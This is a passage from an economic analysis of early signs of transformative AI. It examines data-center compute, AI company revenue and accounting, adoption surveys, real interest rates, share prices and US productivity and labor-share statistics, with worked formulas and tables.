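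Electricity use does not follow computing capacity very closely, because leading chips do about 40 percent more work per watt each year. In Epoch's records for the largest single site, power has doubled every 10 months since 2024 and computing capacity every 7 months. Power has therefore grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year and computing capacity by 3.3. The ratio between them is 1.4, which matches the improvement in chips.

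Measuring chips only by their speed misses further gains. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also includes memory and the connections between chips. Neither figure includes better software, which lets the same data center do more work with no visible change.

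Electricity totals are also a poor guide to what people are using AI for. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, a text query uses at most about 0.6 watt-hours, while an agent's task can use tens of watt-hours. With the same electricity, a gigawatt site could answer about 15 trillion queries in a year at 0.6 watt-hours each, or complete about 290 billion agent tasks at 30 watt-hours each. The difference would matter a great deal to economists.

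Some sites are missing from the counts. Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with an interval from 30 to 79 percent. The database may omit sites under 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. A site with its own gas turbines can run without appearing in a grid operator's figures, although the turbines need an air-quality permit. Epoch also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

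Finding a site does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site 1.5 times the size of Horinger, with 123,000 H100-equivalents that "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Any of them could expand quickly by renting chips that someone else already operates, and satellite images would show no new construction.

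A shift of compute from serving customers to research would matter most for a feedback loop and be the hardest to see. Suppose a company uses 40 percent of a gigawatt for research and the rest to serve customers, then raises the research share to 80 percent. Its research compute would double, and by Greenblatt's suggested formula, in which progress varies with compute to the power of 0.45, its models would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use, chip count and spending would stay the same. Epoch AI's estimates of its compute would not change either, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have and Epoch AI often has to infer their compute from power and spending.

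Customers might notice, because the company would have to ration its service or raise prices. But if demand already exceeds supply, as Sevilla found, rationing has an ordinary explanation. Only the company's own records of how it divides its compute could show the actual cause. Anthropic dropped a check of one such division, between capabilities and safety, partway through METR's assessment.

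## Revenue, adoption, interest rates and share prices

Outsiders can see what an AI company's customers pay, though not how the company divides its compute. Those payments show whether today's AI is worth buying, while bond yields and share prices depend on what investors expect from AI in the future.

### What customers pay

In his spring 2026 review *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but customers stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than overstate it, because free and cheap competing models hold them down.

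Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It passed the 2025 total in the first three months of 2026. The next two quarters looked like this:

| Revenue, 2026 | April–June | July–September | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | almost 50% |
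| Both | $18.3 billion | $27 billion | 48% |

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its November stock market listing, as summarized in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its third-quarter figure comes from an anonymous source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The faster growth came from Anthropic, which was growing about 10-fold a year while OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold. In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep up that pace after it overtook OpenAI, which would mean a real acceleration, or slow to OpenAI's rate. By the third quarter, the two were growing almost equally fast.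 Growth of 48 percent a quarter is about 4.8-fold a year (1.48⁴), roughly the 2025 pace.

Even that pace cannot last long in an ordinary economy. The two companies' third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $108 billion a year, and growing 4.8-fold annually for three more years would take it to about $12 trillion, more than a tenth of current world output. Within about three years, either revenue growth will slow sharply or the revenue itself will be strong evidence of transformation.

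Growth in AI revenue may already be slowing. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its own target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The article attributes this partly to a poor reception for the company's newest model. Customers who dislike one company's model can switch to another's, and Google and Amazon had both just released well-received models. Flat revenue at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. No comparable figure for Anthropic after September is public.

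Revenue can also overstate what customers would pay if prices covered costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Much of OpenAI's spending goes to research on future models, so the loss doesn't show that it sells each answer below cost. Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue.

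### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In late September, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8, the reported figure dropped to $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes most of the difference to accounting.

When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps a cut, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so OpenAI gave them a figure calculated in Anthropic's way, and that figure reached the press without an explanation of the method.

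Counting partner sales in full raised OpenAI's revenue by 40 percent, while subtracting the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's by only 8 percent. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and that they accounted for half of its revenue last year. If OpenAI's partners also kept only 16 percent, a $20 billion cut would require $125 billion in sales, far more than OpenAI has. Either its partners keep a much larger share or the $70 billion included something else.

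The full $100 is the better number for anyone watching for transformative AI, because it measures what customers pay. OpenAI's share is a better guide to what the company can spend. An observer who adds up the full figures needs to leave out the cloud companies' revenue from the same sales to avoid counting the $100 twice.

*Annualized revenue* is an estimate, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, though Forlini notes that companies sometimes extrapolate from a single day. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the revenue actually earned. If OpenAI took in $2.7 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4 billion in September, its annualized revenue would be $48 billion based on September alone, but $40 billion based on the whole quarter.

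Quarterly results can also show growth after sales have stopped growing. If OpenAI's sales stay flat at an annual rate of $50 billion from October to December, it will report $12.5 billion for the quarter, 25 percent more than for the previous one.

### How many people and firms use AI

Revenue does not show how many people are paying or how widely AI has spread. Surveys measure adoption, but their results differ. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three from late 2025. A Census Bureau survey of businesses found that 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent used generative AI for work, and a survey of senior executives produced a figure of 78 percent.

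All three figures could be right. The Census survey counts a three-person bakery and a national retailer as one firm each. If the 18 percent of firms that use AI include most of the large ones, they could employ most of the country's workers. The Census Bureau also changed its questionnaire in late 2025, so a difference between earlier and later figures might come from the new questions rather than a change in AI use.

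The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, known as its Adoption Monitor, collects surveys like these and was last updated on November 18, 2026. In May 2026, 62 percent of Americans said they used generative AI at work or at home, and the share was still rising steadily. Nearly 90 percent of those users used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 16 percent of the population, used it every day.

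Figures for AI use at work conflict. Gallup's survey and one by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming show adoption still rising toward 50 percent of workers, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note the lab published in the summer, had already mentioned a reversal in some workplace surveys. The surveys differ in sample, population and wording, and chance alone can easily move a figure of 45 percent from 1,000 respondents by 4 points between rounds. Because the other two surveys still show growth, the fall is probably specific to Hartley's survey, but another fall in its next round would be harder to dismiss.

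Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what they expected over the next three years. The most surprising result was that executives in most of the countries, led by the United States, Britain and Germany, expected fewer firms to be using generative AI. They expected more use of every other kind of AI, particularly in data processing, robots and autonomous vehicles. On net, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. Executives might be disappointed with their chatbots, or they might expect to replace them with systems that the questionnaire classifies differently. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

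Like benchmark scores, the share of people who use AI becomes less informative as it nears 100 percent. It also counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who delegates most of a job. Korinek and colleagues estimated that firms were using AI for only about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If half of workers use AI, that comes to about an hour of each user's 40-hour week. A rise from one hour to ten would transform the economy without changing the adoption rate. Adoption could also stay low during a transformation if a few AI-run companies took over whole markets while their competitors went on working as before.

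### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Interest rates could move before any of these figures, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus expected inflation, then has to rise to get them to save.

A person consumes c₀ this year and expects to consume c₁ next year. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption c rises, in proportion to c^(−σ), where σ measures aversion to unequal consumption over time. If σ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If σ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. People are also impatient, and value anything next year at e^(−ρ) times what it would be worth today, where ρ is their rate of impatience.

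A person who saves a dollar gives up something worth c₀^(−σ) today. At a real interest rate r, the dollar becomes e^r dollars next year, which are worth e^(r−ρ) × c₁^(−σ). If that is more than the person gave up, people save more and the rate falls. If it is less, they save less and the rate rises. The rate settles where the two are equal:

c₀^(−σ) = e^(r−ρ) × c₁^(−σ).

If consumption grows at rate g, then c₁ = c₀e^g, and taking logarithms gives

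r = ρ + σg.

Now suppose there is a chance δ each year that everyone dies. Savings are useless to people who are dead, so next year is worth less by a further factor of e^(−δ), and the formula becomes

r = ρ + δ + σg.

With impatience of 1 percent a year, the rates are:

| Investors expect | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 10% growth | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction | 8% | 10% |

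Interest rates rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so observers could not tell from a high rate which outcome investors expected.

Rates can also rise because of companies' demand for loans. If AI makes new data centers and factories very profitable, companies will borrow to build them and compete for savings. This can raise rates even if savers have never thought about AI.

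These numbers assume that investors are certain. Suppose that they see only a 10 percent chance that growth will jump from 2 to 10 percent in five years' time, and that σ is 1. The price of a ten-year bond depends on the average value of a dollar across both futures, which gives

r = 1% − (1/10) × ln(0.9 × e^(−0.2) + 0.1 × e^(−0.6)) ≈ 3.3%.

The ten-year rate is only a third of a percentage point higher than it would be without AI. If investors were certain of the jump, the rate would be 7 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI nearly certain within ten years, but they are consistent with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

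### What bond yields have shown

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024) tested the link between growth and rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They used surveys of expected inflation in many countries to work out long-term real rates, and found that rates were higher where people expected faster growth. They concluded that monitoring real rates is a promising way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, they had applied the idea to the low rates of the time and argued that markets were not expecting such AI within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.)

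Their data support the direction of the effect better than its size. Countries' long-run growth forecasts usually differ by only a few percentage points, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave when investors expect growth of 10 or 30 percent.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen. On average, they fell and stayed lower for weeks, with the largest falls on long-term bonds. Yields fell on ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, or came to think that extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance were less likely.

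A release moves yields only by surprising investors, so yields could fall after the release of the best model ever made if investors had expected a bigger advance. Otherwise, it is hard to believe that a better model made investors more pessimistic about growth. Those two years also had few major releases, and inflation reports and central bank decisions moved yields in the same weeks. The study is decent evidence that bond investors did not treat these releases as signs of an approaching transformation, but the models it covers are far weaker than those of late 2026.

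In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence of transformation because it was elevated but within its historical range.

### Why rates could stay low anyway

Growth in the formula means growth in savers' own consumption, which could differ greatly from the growth of the economy. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent but the gains go to a few shareholders. For a worker who expects a flat income, consumption growth is zero, so the formula implies an interest rate of 1 percent instead of 11. Workers who fear a pay cut would save even more. The counterargument is that wealthy people own most financial assets and are the most likely to gain. If they sold bonds to spend their expected fortunes early, rates would rise even if everyone else were anxious.

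Uncertainty also encourages people to save. If growth varies around its average g with a standard deviation s, the formula without extinction risk becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²s².

For ordinary consumption, s is about 2 percentage points, and with σ at 2 the last term is less than a tenth of a point. If people thought AI might make them either very rich or unemployed, s could be 20 points, which would lower the rate by 8 points, half of the rise from 5 to 21 percent in the table. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty did not seem to explain the moves in their data.

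The size of this effect is uncertain because σ in the formula measures both dislike of unequal consumption over time and dislike of risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the growth that AI could bring against the risk of extinction, lists this as a limitation of its model and finds its results extremely sensitive to risk aversion. Models with a separate parameter for each attitude can give quite different interest rates for the same beliefs.

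Investors may also not believe that AI will be transformative, and those who do may have too little money to move the bond market. Someone who expects extinction has no reason to bet on it, since no one would be alive to collect. They could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow.

Bond yields also respond to many things unrelated to AI, including government deficits, central bank purchases, population aging and foreign demand for safe assets. These could hide a rise caused by AI or produce a rise without it. US real rates were above 5 percent by most estimates in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A rise of a percentage point or two would therefore be weak evidence of transformative AI, while a jump of several points would be much stronger if there were no inflation scare or fiscal crisis and central banks were holding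 steady.

### Falling shares and improving models

Shares linked to AI fell in the autumn of 2026 while AI was improving quickly. On October 8, they dropped on the news about OpenAI's accounting (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026). On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent and closed about 12 percent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). On December 4, Nvidia fell another 8 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12 percent. In the same months, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch index, METR reported that time horizons were doubling faster, and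 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A fall of that size requires only a small change in expectations. The simplest formula for a share price is

price = annual profit / (discount rate − profit growth),

where the *discount rate* is the return that investors demand. A company that earns $4 a share, with a discount rate of 8 percent and expected growth of 4 percent a year, is worth $100 a share. If investors lower their growth forecast to 2.7 percent, it is worth $75. Chip investors could have made a revision like that without changing their minds about what AI will eventually do.

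The reasons people gave for the sell-off mostly concerned money and politics rather than whether AI works. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cited worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Nvidia's December fall came a day after its chief executive testified at a Senate hearing.

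Share prices also reflect who profits from AI, which is different from how useful it is. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, as Nolan reported. Such competition hurts shareholders but lets customers use more AI for the same money. In an extreme case, AI could transform the economy while competition kept the profits of every company selling it close to zero.

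The companies' shares did not all move together. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November listing, the largest ever, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By December 4, its shares were 45 percent above their opening offer price. If investors had lost faith in AI, they would hardly have bid up the shares of its largest seller. (New shares often jump soon after a listing, so the 45 percent is not strong evidence of enthusiasm either.)

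Comparing the share prices of different groups of companies might reveal more than any one index. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected transformative AI, shares in AI and whatever it needs would be expensive, while shares in companies that AI could replace would be cheap. In late 2026, an AI developer's shares rose while its chip suppliers' shares fell, which does not fit that pattern neatly.

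The stock market as a whole is an even poorer guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. If profits grow at the same rate as consumption and investors want no extra return for risk, the formula for r gives

price / annual profit = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1)g).

With σ at 1, the market is worth 100 times its annual profits whatever growth investors expect. With σ at 2, it is worth 33 times its profits if they expect 2 percent growth, and 9 times if they expect 10 percent. News that transformative AI was coming could therefore make the whole market fall. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish prefer interest rates as an indicator partly for this reason, since faster expected growth raises them whatever σ is.

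Share prices do give some indication of whether AI companies can keep building. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation, and that it expected to burn through $45 billion this year. It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. If shares stay low, companies will find it harder to raise money for data centers, and a shortage of compute could delay transformative AI. A long slump would therefore be some evidence that transformative AI will arrive later, mainly because the slump would contribute to the delay.

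There is probably not much more to read into it, since the same chip index lost more than a third of its value in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

Chip rents reflect how useful AI is today more directly than share prices do. Todd put the rent of one Nvidia H100 at about $2 an hour in the spring and guessed that it could run about ten AI workers as capable as GPT-5. If AI could fully replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, companies would bid up the rent until it approached what the chip could earn. Rents had fallen about 30 percent a year as chips improved, but they rose 30 percent in the four months before Todd wrote. A popular new coding tool or a temporary shortage could explain that rise. A rise lasting years would be harder to explain away, because a building boom alone would add chips and push rents down.

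## Output and productivity statistics

Share prices and rents reflect the fortunes of AI companies and their suppliers, while official statistics also cover the rest of the economy. A transformation defined by economic growth must eventually appear in those statistics. The *Transformation Tracker*, discussed earlier for its approach to false alarms, is the most systematic attempt to search them for early signs.

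### Twelve series and four grades

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 12 US series. Three come from Nordhaus's tests, and the lab chose the rest because theory predicts that they would rise as machines took over production. These are its ratings of July 1, 2026:

| Series | Rating | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
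| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but within the historical range |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Still on its old upward trend |
| Capital share of electronics, whole supply chain | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak in the 2000s |
| Computing and communications equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
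| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D, share of business assets | Strong | Still on its old upward trend |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Suppose a phone sells for $100. The assembler pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 as profit and spends $50 on parts, and the parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30. Owners of capital then receive $50 of the $100, so the supply-chain capital share is 50 percent. At 100 percent, nobody in the chain would earn wages, and machines would make the phone and everything that goes into it. Binder modeled this self-copying economy, and neither of the two supply-chain series shows any movement toward it.

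The lab grades every series the same way. It fits a straight line to the data from the start of the series, usually 1997, up to 2019, and measures how far the data strayed from the line and how long each departure lasted. It then simulates many histories with the same kind of noise and refits the line to each one, because a line fitted to 22 years of noisy data could easily be a little wrong. After 2019, each simulation fluctuates around the value its line had in 2010. The simulations give the range of values to expect if the series had stayed at its 2010 level.

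Finally, the lab compares a one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral. (Where a series is a share s, the lab first converts it to ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share can't exceed 100 percent but simulated noise could.)

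The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its June research note, based on May readings, listed seven series as neutral, three as mild and two as strong, so one series had moved up a grade by July.

### An old trend with a strong rating

According to the lab's own notes, both of the "strong" series are continuing their historical trends. They are rated "strong" because the baseline is held flat from 2010. Suppose a share rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, as it did long before modern AI, and its one-year average varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. By 2026 its trend will be about 3.2 points above the 2010 level. The 95th percentile of the flat baseline is only about 1.6 points above that level, so the series has a 94 percent chance of being rated "strong" even though its trend hasn't changed.

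If a transformation would make the rating almost certain, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.94, or about 1.06, so an observer who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a transformation should barely raise that estimate. The distortion also works in the other direction, because a series that kept falling at the same steady rate would almost certainly get a "contradictory" rating.

The flat line is still a sensible baseline for counting persistent trends, though a series that had been declining must climb back before it counts as evidence. If machines have been slowly replacing workers for decades, the transformation may have no sharp beginning, and a test for breaks alone would not detect it. But comparing each series with its old trend, extended to today, is a better way to tell whether something new has started. Both strong ratings would probably become neutral on that test, since the lab sees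 no change in either trend.

Six of the 12 series rated mild or strong. If all 12 had fluctuated independently around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 would have rated mild or strong by chance, and the probability of six or more would be 2 percent. But several series overlap. Three describe the makeup of businesses' capital and two describe energy use, so one investment boom in computing, such as the data center boom, could raise most of these at once. Output and the two measures of productivity, the series closest to the definition of transformative AI, were all neutral.

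### A strong quarter in an ordinary year

On November 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that labor productivity outside farming had risen at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent. Productivity was 2.1 percent higher than in the third quarter of 2025. The agency is due to publish revised figures on December 8.

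An annual rate is the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year. Output per hour rose only about 0.9 percent in those three months, and small errors or accidents of timing grow fourfold when statisticians convert a quarter to an annual rate. The figures for earlier quarters come from the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), with the second quarter of 2026 as revised in November:

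| Quarter | Labor productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.9% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% |
| 2025, third | 5.2% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% |
| 2026, third | 3.6% |

Growth over the last four quarters averaged about 2 percent, close to the official 2.1 percent for the year. Growth over the year barely changed after a good quarter because the year to September 2026 gained that quarter's 3.6 percent but dropped the exceptional 5.2 percent of summer 2025, which the year to June had included.

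Productivity has recently grown by 2.1 percent a year, up from an average of 1.5 percent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The recent rate is the same as the average since 1947.

Total factor productivity looks weaker. It differs from labor productivity by the effect of giving workers more equipment:

labor productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour.

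If capital's share of income is 40 percent and companies provide 3 percent more equipment per hour of work, labor productivity rises by 1.2 percent even if nobody uses equipment more effectively. A data center boom could therefore raise labor productivity before AI made production more efficient.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated the probability that the US economy had entered a period of high growth like that of the late 1990s, using a model in which the economy switches between long spells of fast and slow growth. For the last quarter of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. The paper is cautiously optimistic because the two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, before that boom became obvious. But any surge of investment produces this gap, including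 one that later disappoints, so the resemblance is fairly weak evidence of a new boom.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that productivity growth in the 1990s came mainly from rising output, while the current growth has come mainly from falling hours, as it did in the recession year of 2009. Job cuts can raise average productivity without any worker becoming more productive. If eight workers make 11 units an hour each and two make 6, the average is 10, and laying off the two raises it to 11.

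The comparison with 2009 doesn't fit the official data for 2025 very well, because output shrank in 2009 but rose 2.5 percent in 2025, while hours rose 0.4 percent. CSIS is right that hours were growing in the 1990s and are now almost flat. However, early automation would also look roughly like this, with output growing and hardly any extra labor, so the difference in hours is a better argument against a repeat of the 1990s than against an effect from AI.

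### A record low for workers

The official labor share seems to offer a stronger signal. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in nonfarm business received 52.9 percent of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Times of Oman article gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter and calls it a record low, which could be true only if the agency had since raised its second-quarter figure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. It reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

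These shares fall in an AI transformation, as they do in all three of the scenarios for 2030. They can also fall because of inflation. The labor share equals hourly pay divided by the value of what an hour of work produces, which is output per hour multiplied by its price. Its growth is therefore roughly

pay growth − productivity growth − price growth.

Over the year to the second quarter, wages rose 3.7 percent, productivity 2.2 percent and companies' prices 4.9 percent. The labor share therefore fell by about 3.4 percent (3.7 − 2.2 − 4.9 = −3.4), from about 54.7 percent to 52.9 percent. If prices had risen by 2 percent and everything else had been the same, the share would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point. Productivity growth was ordinary, so most of the fall happened because prices rose faster than wages.

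AI may still have had some effect, since pay might have kept up with prices if companies had competed harder for workers. But an observer should check productivity and prices before treating the record as a sign of automation.

### How long a doubling would take to notice

Suppose productivity growth rises from 2 percent to 4 percent on January 1, 2027, and stays there. An observer using a rule like the lab's would wait for the one-year average to exceed the 95th percentile of the averages expected if growth were still 2 percent.

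The 11 quarters from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026 scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If quarters are independent, a four-quarter average has half that scatter, 0.95 points, so the cutoff is

2 + 1.645 × 0.95 ≈ 3.6 percent.

After one quarter of faster growth, the one-year average contains one quarter at 4 percent and three at 2, and should be 2.5 percent. It reaches 4 percent only when the whole year is at the new rate. Eleven quarters are a small sample from a calm period, so the last column repeats the calculation with a scatter of 2.5 points, which puts the cutoff at almost 4.1 percent:

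| Quarters since the step | Expected one-year average | Chance of passing the cutoff, scatter 1.9 | Chance of passing the cutoff, scatter 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 4.0% | 68% | 48% |

With the smaller scatter, the average should pass the cutoff in the fourth quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends, so the signal would arrive in early February 2028, 13 months after the change. With the larger scatter, there is a 52 percent chance that the average would still be below the cutoff then, and a 27 percent chance that it would be below the cutoff both then and a year later.

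The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues adds nearly 2 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027, so this example is close to the start of that path. The delay would be short in that scenario, because growth keeps accelerating and a one-year average of 7 or 8 percent would be unmistakable. An economy that settled at 4 percent would be harder to identify, though it would still be growing faster than in the late 1990s.

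In practice, publication can take longer. A government shutdown delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 until January 8, 2026, when *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth of 4.9 percent at an annual rate and 1.9 percent over the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later reduced its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The quarterly figure rose to 5.2 percent, and by August 2026 the one-year figure had risen to 2.5 percent. The one-year figure changed more because it accumulated small corrections to several quarters. Its increase of 0.6 points is almost a third of the doubling in the example.

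Total factor productivity figures take the longest to publish because statisticians must first estimate the country's capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published results for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* on November 20, 2026, almost 11 months after the year ended.

Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* combined productivity with other data in a model that could detect a change in the productivity trend within a year or two. The Cleveland Fed (2025) says that the model caught the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. An earlier paper by Kahn and Rich had suggested that their method would have caught the 1990s change within a single quarter, so performance on past data was a poor guide to the delay. That earlier paper also found that productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence of a change, and that other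 series had to corroborate it.

The San Francisco Fed tested its model using only the data up to 1997. The model's probabilities of a boom were rising by then but not conclusive, although it now dates the start of a boom to the mid-1990s. The test was still easier than the task economists faced at the time, because it used figures that the agencies corrected later.

### What the accounts leave out

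Statistical offices may also fail to record some of what AI produces. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that conventional statistics will show a transformation only after long lags, because offices must first update their classifications, surveys and even concepts.

Free services are the most familiar gap in the national accounts. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription. The accounts record what subscribers spend but don't explicitly record what the other users get. Coyle and Poquiz list several remedies, such as running experiments that ask people how much they would accept to give up a service, or valuing the free version at the price of the paid one. As a rough check on the size of the gap, 160 million American users at $20 a month comes to $38 billion a year, or about 0.12 percent of GDP, and even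 five times that would be too little to hide a transformation.

Free services can distort GDP more when they replace paid ones. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP falls by $300 even though the person still has a will.

Output statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If customers spend $100 on a model this year and $100 next year, when it is twice as useful, real output has doubled, but measured output stays the same if the index ignores the improvement. Standard methods assume that a product's characteristics stay much the same, and AI models can improve substantially with no change in price. The two largest AI developers' combined revenue is equivalent to about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, so if statistics missed a doubling in quality, they would currently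 omit at most about that much output.

Much AI is also an input to other companies' work. If a law firm uses AI to handle twice as many cases, GDP should include the extra cases, but the national accounts will show a more productive legal industry without identifying AI as the cause. Statistical offices don't collect separate data on the AI services that firms buy. Surveys usually group these services with other software, and some AI is built into products such as search engines and Microsoft 365. Adoption surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI but not how much. Coyle and Poquiz propose using administrative or transaction records to find out what firms buy.

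It is least clear how national accounts should treat creative work made by AI. When a company makes a film that it will use for several years, national accountants count the film as an investment, valued at its cost or its market price. Suppose an advertising film used to cost $50,000 and AI can now make an equally good one for $50. If the film is valued at cost, the company's investment has fallen by 99.9 percent. A market price may be hard to establish, because it is unclear what counts as one unit of an AI-generated song or whether it is worth as much as one by a famous band.

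For now, these gaps could hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, which matters when a forecaster is trying to distinguish 2 percent from 2.5. They could become much larger if cheap AI replaced work that people now pay a great deal for. In an extreme case, measured output might stagnate while people received far more than before, and a threshold based on GDP growth would not be met. The accounts are therefore more likely to miss a transformation than to show one that hasn't happened, although an investment boom can still create a false signal.

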